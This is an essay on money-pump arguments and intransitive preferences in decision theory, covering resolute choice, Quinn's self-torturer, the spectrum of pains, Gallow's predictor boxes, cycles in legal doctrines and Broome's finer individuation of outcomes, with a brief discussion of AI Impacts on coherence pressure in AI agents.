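She doesn't need to trust herself after a mistake, because we can argue by contradiction. Suppose that it would be rational to refuse the first offer. Then she would reach the second offer without having made an irrational choice. Suppose that refusing this offer would also be rational. Then she would reach the third offer, still without having made an irrational choice, and take Cardiff. So refusing the second offer would mean getting Cardiff when she could have had Bangkok, which she prefers, and that is not rational. She would therefore take Bangkok at the second offer. But then refusing the first offer would mean getting Bangkok when she could have had Amsterdam less £1, which she prefers, so refusing it was not rational either. The argument assumes only that she stays rational, and goes on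 trusting herself to be rational, as long as she has made no irrational choice.

Her loss can be as large as the dealer likes if a one-cent difference never changes her preferences between cities, however much she has already lost. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a long series in which the last offer is Cardiff for 1 cent, the one before it is Bangkok for 2 cents, the one before that is Amsterdam for 3 cents, and so on back to a first offer of Amsterdam for just over a million dollars. She prefers each offer to the next, so she takes the first. Few people have preferences that robust, but the small version of the argument doesn't require them.

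Some defenders of cycles recommend a different kind of foresight, in which the traveller avoids, where she can, any move that may lead to an outcome she would never choose from everything available at the start. She would never choose Amsterdam less £1 when Amsterdam is also available, so on this view she should refuse the first offer. The main reply in *Money-Pump Arguments* is that the proof by contradiction still applies. If she refuses, she expects to end up with Bangkok, and she prefers Amsterdam less £1 to Bangkok. The advice works only if outcomes she no longer expects still count in her decision.

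### Making a plan and keeping to it

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed another way out in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A *resolute* person considers every outcome her choices could lead to, picks one that is worth choosing, and then carries out the sequence of choices that leads to it. The traveller would plan to refuse all three offers, then do so and fly to Amsterdam with her money. Rabinowicz notes that this helps only if her cycle is benign. If she can't justify choosing any outcome from the whole set, she has no outcome to plan for.

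The difficulty comes at the third offer, when the dealer can no longer charge her anything and she only has to choose between Amsterdam and Cardiff. The plan requires Amsterdam, but she prefers Cardiff. Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that if she still prefers Cardiff, all things considered, it would be irrational to choose Amsterdam. The plan was meant to avoid a worse result than she could otherwise have had, and she can now do better still by abandoning it.

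McClennen's own answer, as Rabinowicz reports it, is that adopting a plan changes how the agent later evaluates the options. By the time the third offer comes, she prefers Amsterdam. This stops the pump, but only because she no longer has the cycle. In Gustafsson's words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments," since a defender of cycles wanted to show that she could keep hers.

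Perhaps the plan binds her, so that she cannot accept the later offers. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, this would add an option that the original problem does not contain. The dealer could then redesign the problem so that binding herself is possible but costs too much to be worthwhile. Rabinowicz is more sympathetic to planning. He argues that a resolute person makes a new decision each time she refuses an offer, so the sequence of refusals was open to her all along. But he regards the ability to carry out the plan as a kind of self-control, which people have to different degrees. It is good to have, though someone who lacks it can still be rational in each decision she makes.

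The traveller might instead care about keeping to her plan. Then at the third offer she chooses between "Amsterdam, having kept my plan" and "Cardiff, having broken it", and she may well prefer the first. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, because her reasons for making the plan no longer apply at the third offer, so her past decision is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this requirement goes beyond the usual formal approach to decision theory, which does not restrict what a person may care about. This seems to me the most doubtful part of his case, as many sensible people attach some value to doing what they resolved to do.

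Piper, in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, offers a reason for keeping a resolution even when it has become burdensome. Phoebe resolves to drive her sick friend Timothy to hospital, but when the time comes she is inclined to pay a limousine service to take him instead, which would be less of a burden to her overall. Piper thinks that preserving a unified and coherent self is a good that justifies driving him anyway. But Piper also counts transitive preferences as part of that coherence. If we accept this defence of resolute choice, it gives the traveller a reason to get rid of her cycle rather than a way to live with it.

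### Whether the loss shows irrationality

Even if we accept that the traveller would pay, it is a further step to call her preferences irrational, and Rabinowicz does not take it. He points out that we can judge an attitude by its consequences or by the grounds for it. If a person has good grounds for each preference in a cycle, say because the options differ in several respects, a dealer's ability to exploit her may not be enough to show that those preferences are irrational.

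In his analogy, someone has good reason to distrust her own future beliefs. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that a brainwashing tomorrow will lower her confidence in some claim to 1/2. She now thinks that if this happens, the claim will still have a probability of 3/4. A bookmaker sells her two bets today. One costs £1 and pays £5 if her confidence drops to 1/2. The other costs £15 and pays £20 if the claim is true, with a refund if her confidence doesn't drop. Both are fair by her present beliefs, since 1/5 × 5 = 1 and 3/4 × 20 = 15.

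If her confidence doesn't drop, she loses £1 on the first bet and gets her £15 back on the second. If it does drop, she makes £4 on the first bet. The bookmaker then offers to buy back the second for £10, which looks fair to her because 1/2 × £20 = £10, so she loses £5 on it. She loses £1 either way, even though her distrust of tomorrow's beliefs was reasonable. Foreseeing this does not prevent the loss if the bookmaker adds a small bonus to each bet and she knows that he will make tomorrow's offer whatever she does today.

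The analogy is not perfect, as Rabinowicz says, because the traveller doesn't expect her judgement to get worse. She loses money although her preferences stay the same. So he adds a comparison with a couple who share their savings. The wife prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff, and the husband prefers Cardiff to Bangkok. A dealer can let the wife swap Amsterdam for Bangkok, the husband swap Bangkok for Cardiff, and the wife swap Cardiff for Amsterdam, charging a fee each time. The couple loses money although neither of them has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz thinks a person at different times is in a similar position, and that rationality applies to each decision separately. But the couple is easier to excuse, because husband and wife disagree with each other, while the traveller has the same preferences at noon as she had at eleven.

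Gustafsson's argument requires two principles here. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free. The second is that being rational can't depend on luck, so if some possible situation would force a person with certain preferences to be irrational, those preferences are irrational in every situation, even if she never meets a dealer. Someone who thinks rationality means doing well in the situations one is likely to face will reject the second principle and consider the rarity of money pumps relevant.

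Another worry is that money pump arguments prove too much. Suppose a dealer offers a person a little more money at each of infinitely many steps. She can stop at any step and keep what she has, but if she never stops, she must return it all and pay a fine. At every step, accepting one more offer seems better than stopping, so an ordinary preference for more money appears to lead to a loss. *Money-Pump Arguments* again uses backward induction to reply. If she expected to accept every later offer, accepting the first would mean paying the fine, so rationality can't require her to accept them all. Wherever she stops, however, she misses a sure gain, since she could have had more by going on. Gustafsson concludes that it is irrational to pay for something one could have kept for free, but that missing a sure gain is not a sign of irrationality.

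This distinction matters for an earlier problem in Rabinowicz's *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001). The traveller holds Amsterdam, and the dealer offers her Bangkok, then Cardiff, then Amsterdam plus £1, stopping if she refuses. At the last offer she would keep Cardiff, which she prefers to Amsterdam even with £1 added. She would therefore refuse to give up Bangkok for Cardiff, and so she refuses Bangkok at the start. She keeps Amsterdam, though accepting all three offers would have given her Amsterdam plus £1. This is self-defeating, but by Gustafsson's standard it isn't yet evidence against her preferences, because the dealer gains nothing. He does gain in the later pump, where she pays to end the offers.

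### Pumping through a step of indifference

Ruling out cycles doesn't establish transitivity, because someone may prefer A to B and B to C but be indifferent between A and C. A dealer could let her swap A for C and then charge her for swapping C for B and B for A. This requires the extra premise that she will swap options when she is indifferent between them. The dealer can't rely on that, because she might just as well decline. The pump that ends with a first payment fails for the same reason.

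We can close this gap with the stronger premise that even a tiny loss breaks a tie. Then, if she is indifferent between A and C, she prefers C to A minus a penny. If she also prefers A to B by more than a penny, she prefers A minus a penny to B, B to C, and C to A minus a penny. These preferences form a cycle, so the earlier pump applies to them.

The coffee drinker has two steps of indifference instead of one, so the conversion takes two losses. As before, she prefers cup 0 to cup 100 but is indifferent between cups 0 and 50 and between cups 50 and 100. If tiny losses break ties, then:

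- she prefers cup 0 less 2p to cup 100, because she cares more about the sugar than about 2p;
- she prefers cup 100 to cup 50 less 1p, because she was indifferent between the cups and the second now costs her a penny;
- she prefers cup 50 less 1p to cup 0 less 2p, for the same reason.

Whether the premise is plausible depends on why she is indifferent. If she judges taste and money separately and can't taste any difference between two cups, it makes sense to let a penny decide. But if she combines taste and money into one overall impression, and notices only differences above a threshold, a penny leaves her indifferent. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of someone who is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and remains indifferent if the trip to Boston costs $1. Gustafsson grants that the premise is a special case of transitivity, so using it against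 such a person assumes part of what he wants to prove. He replies that someone whose indifference persists in this way is vulnerable to a variant of the pump he uses against incomplete preferences.

He also offers a different route, which avoids breaking ties. Suppose the coffee drinker can choose between three draws, in which the colour of a ball determines which cup she gets:

| | Red | White | Blue |
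|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | Cup 0 | Cup 100 | Cup 50 |
| Draw 2 | Cup 100 | Cup 50 | Cup 0 |
| Draw 3 | Cup 50 | Cup 0 | Cup 100 |

She prefers the result of draw 1 to that of draw 2 if the ball is red, and is indifferent between them if it is white or blue. Similarly, she prefers the result of draw 2 to that of draw 3 only if the ball is blue, and the result of draw 3 to that of draw 1 only if it is white, and is otherwise indifferent. If she always prefers a draw whose result is better for one color and equally good for the other two, she strictly prefers draw 1 to draw 2, draw 2 to draw 3, and draw 3 to draw 1, which is a cycle.

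The premise is a dominance principle, which compares the draws colour by colour. If the three colours are equally likely, each draw gives the coffee drinker a one-in-three chance of each cup. Someone who cares only about her chances of getting each cup would be indifferent between all three draws, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework treats them as the same lottery. A coffee drinker who knows that her preferences are intransitive therefore has a reason to compare draws by their chances instead. Gustafsson accepts the dominance principle on independent grounds and answers well-known counterexamples to it elsewhere in the book. Still, it is a substantial extra assumption, which he does not need against the traveller, who has a strict cycle from the start.

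His full argument for transitivity also requires completeness, because it has to rule out someone who prefers A to B and B to C but can't compare A with C. It therefore depends on the separate and more controversial money pump against incomplete preferences.

### What rests on the argument

The theorems about utility functions assume transitivity, so defending it requires a separate argument, either the money pump argument or a more direct appeal to what preferences are like.

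The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two arguments of the direct kind. Davidson compared preference to length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what measuring length with numbers meant, so we try to interpret people's judgements of length as transitive. He thought we should do the same with preference. The analogy helps if we already want to measure preferences on one scale. But the tenant who chose flats by a majority of criteria had a clear rule and a clear answer for every pair, so it seems strained to say that she didn't prefer any flat to another.

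The other argument is that preferences should guide choice, which a cycle doesn't do when all three options are available. A critic can answer that some preferences are real even though they could never guide a choice. For example, we have preferences about which ticket wins a lottery, though nobody chooses the winner. I don't find this answer very satisfying, since the traveller does have to choose a city. A better answer would be a reasonable rule for choosing from a cycle.

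A *coherence argument* tries to show that people who break the axioms of expected utility expose themselves to avoidable losses. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the case against cycles comes first, and the argument for transitivity turns every other complete but intransitive pattern of preferences into a cycle. The independence axiom in its usual form depends on transitivity and completeness, and the argument for continuity depends on all three. So if some cycles are rational, the case for expected utility loses its first step.

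Gustafsson has a money pump for a weak form of independence that does not assume transitivity, so rejecting transitivity does not by itself undermine it. This form of independence says only that someone who prefers one option to another must not reverse that preference when both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. It is not enough to derive expected utility, even together with the other axioms. And anyone who defends cycles by denying that a sure loss shows irrationality must reject this pump as well.

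### Whether losses push agents towards coherence

In Gustafsson's version of the argument, the pump need never happen. He doesn't aim to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to do any harm. He also doesn't claim that anyone with cyclic preferences can be expected to lose money, notice, and change, though people sometimes draw that prediction from the argument.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, considered the prediction because some people use coherence arguments to forecast how advanced AI systems will behave. Katja Grace's page for the group lists conditions that would have to hold before an agent changed itself. The agent would have to detect the cycle, which may be hard if it involves preferences scattered over thousands of pairs. The risk of loss would have to be large enough to deserve attention. The agent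 would have to respond by wanting to become coherent rather than concluding that the loss was fine because each trade was good. It would also have to be able to change its own preferences.

The traveller might meet none of these conditions. She may never compare all three cities in one week, dealers who exploit cycles are rare, and if she did lose £3, she could avoid that dealer and keep her preferences. Someone with power over an agent, such as the developer of an AI system, could change the agent's preferences instead. But AI Impacts doubts that coherence would give a developer much extra reason to do this, since the developer would mainly want the system's preferences to match their own.

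The page still concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, though possibly "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". In its example, a creature is indifferent between a red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen. This is inconsistent, because it could trade fifteen blue balls for a red one and then trade the red one back for ten. If the creature reformed, it would be more likely to settle on a rate of about twelve than to start wanting something unrelated, such as a dolphin ride. So the pressure, where it exists, would tend to produce a less wasteful version of the agent's original preferences.

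Losses constrain outward behaviour less than one might expect, because coherence alone rules out very little. AI Impacts cites a point by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that any sequence of actions fits some utility function, namely one that ranks that exact history above all others. Even the traveller's three payments are coherent if she most wanted to make exactly those trades. We can fault her only if we assume, as in the money pump argument, that she cares about cities and money and not about the trading itself.

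## Cases in which a cycle looks reasonable

The traveller gave no reasons for her three preferences between cities, so it is easy to advise her to change one of them. This advice is harder to give when each preference in the cycle makes sense on its own. Philosophers and legal scholars have described several such cases.

### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's essay *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994, first published in 1990) is about a man who agrees to wear a device that sends an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. At the start of each week he can try out different settings. The dial then returns to its previous position, and he can leave it there or turn it up by one. He gets $10,000 for each turn, but he may never turn the dial back.

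The cycle follows from three premises:

- He cannot feel any difference between one setting and the next.
- All he cares about is having more money and less pain.
- He would rather have no pain and no money than $10 million and the pain of setting 1,000.

The first two premises imply that he prefers setting 1 with $10,000 to setting 0, setting 2 with $20,000 to setting 1 with $10,000, and so on up to setting 1,000. But he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, so his preferences form a cycle. The coffee drinker who could not taste a single grain of sugar was only indifferent between neighbouring cups. If someone offered her a penny for every extra grain, and she still preferred cup 0 to cup 999 with £9.99, she would have a cycle too.

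Quinn thought most of us resemble this man in some way, since we like to eat but also care about our appearance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* mentions addiction and environmental destruction as other cases in which each choice may seem fine but the whole series serves us badly.

According to orthodox decision theory, the self-torturer is irrational because no utility function fits his preferences. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, find this unsatisfying on its own because it doesn't explain what is wrong with accepting $10,000 for something he can't feel, or with refusing to live in agony for any amount of money.

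Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, whose reply Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss, deny that neighbouring settings are equally painful. They imagine that the man tries the settings in various orders, describes each as "not painful", "slightly painful" and so on, and then learns how often he used each description for each setting. Since he describes the lowest and highest settings differently, the frequencies must change somewhere in between. He might call one setting slightly painful 96.3 per cent of the time and the next 96 per cent of the time, and otherwise call them moderately painful. He should then expect a little more pain at the higher setting, and at some point the extra pain will no longer be worth the money.

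Tenenbaum and Raffman object that he may care only about how he feels now, and that the words he uses on other occasions don't show that he feels a difference now. They also think the reply fails for some smokers. Suppose each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. A smoker may prefer smoking the next cigarette to skipping it, however many she has smoked, and yet prefer never smoking to a lifetime of it. She has no hidden damage to discover, and she faces the same trade-off with every cigarette.

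This example seems easier for orthodox decision theory than the original one, though. Let the pleasure of a cigarette be worth s, and let it cause cancer, which costs her C, with probability p. If one cigarette is worth smoking, s is greater than pC. A thousand cigarettes give her pleasure worth 1,000 times s, and the chance that at least one of them causes cancer is less than 1,000p, so they are worth smoking as well. If her pleasures and risks add up like this, she is mistaken to approve of each cigarette but not of the total. Awkwardly, this also means that she should either smoke at every opportunity or never start, so it would never be sensible to smoke only a few.

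### Vagueness and the point where he should stop

Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* treats the puzzle of the self-torturer as a version of the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap. But if it always did, we could keep removing grains until only five were left and still have a heap. Most philosophers conclude that one grain does make the difference at some point, although it is either unknowable or indeterminate which one.

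Elson borrows a practical example from Richard Tuck. A shepherd wants to build a cairn by nightfall. One stone more or less never seems to matter, so at every moment he seems to have no reason to start work. If a cairn needed exactly 15 stones, and each took half an hour to fetch, then in a ten-hour day he should clearly rest for two and a half hours and then begin. The number is actually vague, so it's unclear when he should begin, but it doesn't follow that he should never begin.

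Tenenbaum and Raffman had anticipated a reply of this kind. They say the self-torturer must decide at each setting whether a small increase in pain is worth the money, so he is not just looking for the boundary between bearable and unbearable pain. Elson answers that this comparison can have a vague boundary too. In his model, the money the man has at setting x is worth 5x, and the pain has a disvalue of about 1.33 to the power of x. The man should stop at setting 10, where the net value is about 32.5, compared with 31.9 at setting 9 and 31.7 at setting 11. By setting 16 he is worse off than when he started.

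If his values are less exact, there is a range of settings any of which might be the best. Elson thinks the man should stop somewhere in that range, because stopping outside it is definitely worse than he could have done. So he does not always have good reason to turn the dial, even if nobody can name the turn he should refuse.

This is a good reply if each turn hurts slightly more than the last. But Elson sets aside Quinn's assumption that the man can't feel the difference, which he grants is a problem for every view. If pain is bad only because of how it feels, and a turn of the dial doesn't change how the man feels, it is hard to see why he should ever refuse $10,000.

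In his weekly trials, the self-torturer may find that two settings feel the same when he compares them directly, but that only one of them feels the same as a third. In the earlier example, where the threshold is 50 grains, cup 50 tastes the same as cup 0 but cup 51 does not. One grain has changed the coffee drinker's experience, though she can't detect the change by comparing cups 50 and 51. If the self-torturer finds differences like this, he has a reason to doubt that a turn of the dial leaves his pain unchanged. It would be odd for him to mind only the differences he can feel when he compares two settings directly, since once he stops he will live with one setting for the rest of his life and have nothing to compare it with.

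Tenenbaum and Raffman prefer to keep all the man's preferences and add to the theory of choice. They call avoiding a life of pain a vague project, one that, like writing a book, he doesn't complete at any definite moment. Rationality requires him to take the means the project needs. It also permits him to act for the project at some moments even though his preferences at those moments, considered in isolation, favour something else. He may therefore stop at a low setting although he prefers the next one. Quinn also accepted the cycle as genuine, and advised the man to pick a reasonable stopping point and keep to it, much as McClennen's resolute person would. Anyone convinced by Elson's answer doesn't need such permissions.

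### The spectrum of pains

Unnoticeable differences play no part in an argument that the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin developed in the 1990s. Start with two years of torture, and compare it with a pain that is slightly less intense but lasts ten times as long. The twenty years seem worse. Two hundred years of a pain that is slightly milder again seem worse still. If we continue like this, we eventually reach a mild headache that lasts for an unimaginably long time. The argument has three premises:

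- For any pain, there is a slightly milder pain that would be worse if it lasted much longer.
- A finite number of such steps leads from torture to a mild headache.
- Two years of torture are worse than a mild headache of any length.

If "worse than" is transitive, the first two premises imply that the headache is worse than the torture, which contradicts the third. Rachels and Temkin concluded that we should doubt transitivity. Their argument is about which outcomes are worse, but anyone who always prefers the less bad of two outcomes would also have cyclic preferences.

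The judgements fit the threshold rule that produced a cycle among flats D, E and F. Duration decides between two pains of similar intensity, but intensity decides when the difference in intensity is large. Muñoz suggests a similar reading of another of Temkin's examples. Temkin could spend $1,100 on a good fireplace, $800 on a simpler one, or nothing. The good one seemed worth the extra $300, and the simple one seemed worth $800, but $1,100 seemed too much for any fireplace. Muñoz explores the hypothesis that every alleged case of this sort, including the spectrum argument's relatives in population ethics, really involves fixed values with several dimensions. This would explain how the judgements can form a cycle, but it doesn't show that they are correct. If the simple fireplace is worth more than $800 and the improvement is worth more than $300, a natural conclusion is that the good fireplace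 is worth more than $1,100 and that price only sounds like too much.

We could also say that nobody has reliable intuitions about the headache, which would last 2 × 10^99 years if there were a hundred levels of pain and the duration increased tenfold at each step. If the badness of a pain were its intensity multiplied by its duration, the headache would be far worse than the torture. But many people feel confident that it isn't, and their confidence doesn't seem to depend on picturing the number of years.

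They can instead deny one of the steps. A simple formula shows that they can do this without claiming that one of two almost identical pains is so much worse that no length of the other could match it, which would be implausible. Let the badness of a pain be i × t/(t + 1), where i is its intensity and t is its length in years. Making a pain longer then always makes it worse, but its badness never reaches i. Two years of torture at intensity 100 have a badness of about 66.7. A pain of intensity 67 exceeds this if it lasts for more than 200 years, but a pain of intensity 66 never does. So if a series starts with this torture and each pain is worse than the one before, the series can't get down to intensity 66.

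Intensities 67 and 66 are still close together. One year at 67 has a badness of 33.5 and two years at 66 have a badness of 44, so the milder pain can easily be worse if it lasts longer. The step fails only when the stronger pain has already lasted so long that extra years add very little to its badness.

This is also the weak point of the formula. In the series with tenfold increases, 200 years at intensity 98 have a badness of 97.5, so no length of pain at intensity 97 could be worse. That is hard to accept if the sufferer would feel every later century as keenly as the first. A formula that discounts extra years more gradually would move the failure later in the series, but any formula that limits the badness of a long, mild pain must eventually discount extra years heavily. A defender of transitivity can add that it is vague which step fails, which would explain why each step looks convincing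 by itself. Elson's remaining difficulty about imperceptible differences doesn't arise here, because every step can be large enough to notice.

### Gallow's three boxes

Comparing pain with money, or intensity with duration, is hard, and one might blame the cycles on that. In Gallow's example, which he calls Utility Cycle, the player cares only about money. She may take one of three boxes, A, B or C. A predictor has already guessed which one she will take and has filled the boxes accordingly, sometimes with a bill that she must pay:

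| Her choice | Prediction was A | Prediction was B | Prediction was C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

Whichever box she takes, there is an 80 per cent chance that the predictor foresaw it and a 10 per cent chance of each of the two wrong predictions.

Her choice can't affect the contents, so causal decision theory tells her to weight each payoff by how likely she thinks each prediction is, without assuming that she takes that box. Let a, b and c be the probabilities she gives to taking A, B and C. She then thinks that the predictor chose C with probability 0.1a + 0.1b + 0.8c, and B with probability 0.1a + 0.8b + 0.1c. Box A gains her $100 if the prediction was C and costs her $100 if it was B, so

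U(A) = 100(0.1a + 0.1b + 0.8c) − 100(0.1a + 0.8b + 0.1c) = 70(c − b).

In the same way,

U(B) = 70(a − c)

U(C) = 70(b − a).

Now suppose that she can take only A or B. Then c is 0 and b is 1 − a, so U(A) = 70a − 70 and U(B) = 70a. Box B is better by 70, however likely she thinks she is to take it. Likewise, C is better by 70 in a choice between B and C, and A is better by 70 in a choice between C and A. She therefore prefers B to A, C to B and A to C.

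One way to avoid the cycle is to give up causal decision theory. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, weights each payoff from a box by its probability given that she takes that box. Each box is then worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 0, so she is indifferent between all three.

Gallow rejects this way out because of a version of Newcomb's problem. There are two boxes, L and M, and a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time. If the predictor expected L, there is $100 in L and $110 in M. If the predictor expected M, there is nothing in L and $10 in M. An evidential decision theorist values L at 0.9 × 100 = 90 and M at 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20, so she takes L, although M always contains $10 more. Gallow imagines her playing for Oliver, a poor orphan who can see into the boxes. Oliver will ask for M whatever he sees. She would give up $60 of his money to stop him from telling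 her what he sees, because she values L less $60 at 30 and knows that she would take M if she listened. Gallow thinks no rational agent would do this. He therefore keeps the weak causal principle behind the cycle, which says that if one of two options has the higher utility whichever you choose, you should take it.

### Paying for a box that was free

Someone who follows this principle will lose money. Suppose the player tells an assistant to take box A. The assistant offers to take B instead for $60, and says that C is no longer available. Keeping A is worth 70a − 70 to her and switching is worth 70a − 60, so she pays. The assistant can make her a similar offer whichever box she names first, so knowing this in advance doesn't help her. The box she ends up with pays nothing on average, so she loses an average of $60 a game. She could have had the same box for free by naming it first and refusing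 to switch.

She will also pay to change the order of her options. Suppose she must first either take A or give it up and choose between B and C. She knows she would choose C over B, and she prefers A to C, so she takes A. If she is offered B first instead, she takes B by the same reasoning. Since she prefers B to A by 70, she would pay $60 to be offered B first.

Causal decision theorists also make less money than their rivals in Newcomb's problem, but they usually reply that this is because the predictor leaves less money for them. As Gallow points out, they can't give that reply here. A player who was indifferent between the boxes would face the same contents and keep her $60.

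Many theorists hold that an irrelevant extra option can't make a bad choice acceptable. A diner who chooses steak over chicken, for example, shouldn't switch to chicken on hearing that there is also fish. The boxes seem to break this rule, because each box is unacceptable when paired with one of the others, but presumably some box is acceptable when all three are available. Gallow replies that C is relevant to the choice between A and B, because it gives the player a new reason to prefer A to B, namely that A is better than C and C is better than B. He counts a new option as relevant whenever it creates a cycle with the old ones. In the choice between all three boxes, he recommends indifference.

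This saves the rule about irrelevant options, though partly by exempting the cases that looked like counterexamples. It doesn't prevent the loss of $60, which Gallow accepts and calls an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons. In the usual tragedy, each herdsman gains by adding a cow to a shared pasture, but together they ruin it. Gallow thinks that a person who can't bind her later self is like a series of agents who can't coordinate, so a series of rational choices can lead her to a predictable loss.

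The comparison has the same weakness as Rabinowicz's comparison with the couple who share their savings, because the player wants the same money throughout but has no way to keep to a decision. Gallow grants that if rationality requires people to carry out a good plan once they have made it, the problem disappears for both causal and evidential theorists. If it doesn't, he thinks we should be more careful about arguing from a predictable loss to irrationality, including in arguments against evidential decision theory.

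Whether the player's preferences are cyclic also depends on what we mean by a preference. In *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism*, Sobel (1997) distinguishes pairwise preferences, which are certain hypothetical choices, from preferences proper, which compare how a person actually values the options. Sobel argues that pairwise preferences can cycle even when they are rational, but that preferences proper cannot. The distinction fits the boxes well. Suppose all three are available and the player thinks she will take A, B or C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their utilities are then −7, 21 and −14, so B ranks first, A second and C last. The cycle appears only when we combine her preferences from three decisions, in each of which she has different beliefs about what she will do.

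### Cycles in the law

Someone's choices can also form a cycle even though her own preferences are a consistent ranking. Katz and Sandroni (2016), in *The Inevitability and Ubiquity of Cycling in All Feasible Legal Regimes*, give an example involving the defence of duress. The law excuses a man who helps with a bank robbery because a gang threatens him with serious burns, but not if the gang only threatens to destroy his manuscript. The man prefers helping with the robbery to suffering the burns, and suffering the burns to losing the manuscript, and he chooses accordingly in both cases. But when he must either help with the robbery or lose the manuscript, he obeys the law and loses the manuscript.

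Katz and Sandroni prove a general theorem from the following assumptions:

- There are finitely many alternatives, at least three, and people choose between two at a time.
- In every pair, the law permits one option or both.
- A law-abiding citizen has a complete, transitive ranking without ties, and chooses whichever legal option she ranks higher.

A legal system is *option-stratified* if a single utility function determines which options are legal. When a citizen chooses between two options, both are legal if their utilities are equal, and otherwise only the one with the higher utility is. The theorem is that an option-stratified system never makes a citizen's choices cyclic, and that any other system does so for at least one way the citizen could rank the options.

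Choices in an option-stratified system cannot form a cycle. If they did, each option the citizen chose would have a number at least as high as the one she rejected, so all the numbers in the cycle would be equal. Every option would then be legal, and she would follow her own ranking, which has no cycle.

For the second half, Katz and Sandroni examine how a system can fail to be option-stratified. In the duress case, the law permits either option when the choice is between robbery and burns, or between burns and losing the manuscript, but it forbids robbery when the alternative is losing the manuscript. A citizen who ranks robbery first, burns second and losing the manuscript last will choose in a cycle. A cycle also arises if the law requires x over y and y over z but permits either x or z, and a citizen prefers z to x. Katz and Sandroni show that if no ranking leads to a cycle, they can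 construct a utility function that matches the law.

An option-stratified system would avoid these cycles, but it would be a bad one. Suppose one option is worth a million dollars to a woman and another is worth one dollar, and neither affects anyone else. If she may choose freely between them, they must have the same number. Now suppose that each would put a bystander at risk compared with a third option. The law must then either let her impose the risk for a dollar as well as for a million, or forbid it in both cases. It couldn't take account of how much she would gain, which courts normally consider when deciding whether someone was negligent.

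Cycles can also arise when each legal doctrine fits a ranking on its own. One doctrine might cover the robber's choices between robbery and burns and between robbery and the manuscript, while another covers the choice between burns and the manuscript. Each doctrine has a utility function, and the two never conflict, but no single utility function fits both. Katz and Sandroni prove that no method of combining doctrines that follows the applicable doctrines whenever they all give the same result can guarantee a system without cycles.

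The theorem guarantees a cycle only for some possible citizen, who may care about unusual things. The stronger claim that every workable legal system contains many cycles also relies on examples. Katz and Sandroni find the same pattern in self-defence, necessity and negligence, and think no legal system could do without such doctrines. The examples show that someone's choices can form a cycle even when her preferences don't. This distinction is hard to draw on the revealed preference view, which identifies preferences with choices.

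### Describing the options more finely

Perhaps the duress case contains no cycle. Robbing a bank to escape serious burns and robbing it to save a manuscript are different acts, and most people would judge them differently even if the law didn't. If we count them as two options, the preferences don't form a cycle.

Suppose a traveller flies from Amsterdam to Cardiff, from Cardiff to Bangkok and from Bangkok to Amsterdam, and gladly pays all three fares. If her options are cities, she seems to have cyclic preferences. But she may enjoy the round trip itself, in which case her options are whole journeys, and a utility function can give the round trip a higher number than a stay in any one city. We can test this description by checking whether she would choose the round trip over a month in one city at the same price, and whether she would refuse to pay a dealer to keep exchanging tickets she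 never uses.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome defended transitivity by describing outcomes more finely. In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. Broome suggests that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. Maurice can then rank four outcomes from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

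Unfortunately, we can remove every cycle in this way. If we describe each city together with the alternative, the first traveller's three cities become six outcomes, such as "Amsterdam when Bangkok was available" and "Amsterdam when Cardiff was available". Each of her preferences then compares two outcomes that appear in no other comparison, so we can give the preferred outcome a utility of 1 and the rejected one a utility of 0. The same method works for any number of options. Transitivity only constrains preferences that share an outcome, and now none do, so nobody could violate it.

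Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If they don't, rationality requires indifference between them. The traveller prefers A(B) to B(A), B(C) to C(B), and C(A) to A(C), where A(B) is Amsterdam when Bangkok was available, and so on. If nothing justifies a preference between A(B) and A(C), between B(A) and B(C), or between C(A) and C(B), she must be indifferent within each of these pairs, and her three preferences again form a cycle. Maurice avoids a cycle only if it is rational for him to mind being a coward.

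This gives transitivity some content, but only with a judgement about what it is rational to care about, which the usual axioms of decision theory don't supply. Followers of David Hume, who think that no preference is irrational in itself, can't accept Broome's requirements of indifference. They could instead ask the traveller whether she actually cares which other city was available. Most people with cyclic preferences would probably say no, and transitivity would still apply to them. But someone who said yes would escape criticism, however arbitrary her answer was.

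Katz and Sandroni raise another objection to splitting options. Splitting makes using force legally in self-defence and using it illegally to protect a manuscript different options. But nobody can choose between using force legally and losing a manuscript, because force is illegal when only the manuscript is at stake, so the citizen's choices can't give her a complete ranking of the options. This is a serious problem if preferences are choices, but if they are judgements, she can still have a view about which outcome is worse even though no situation offers both.

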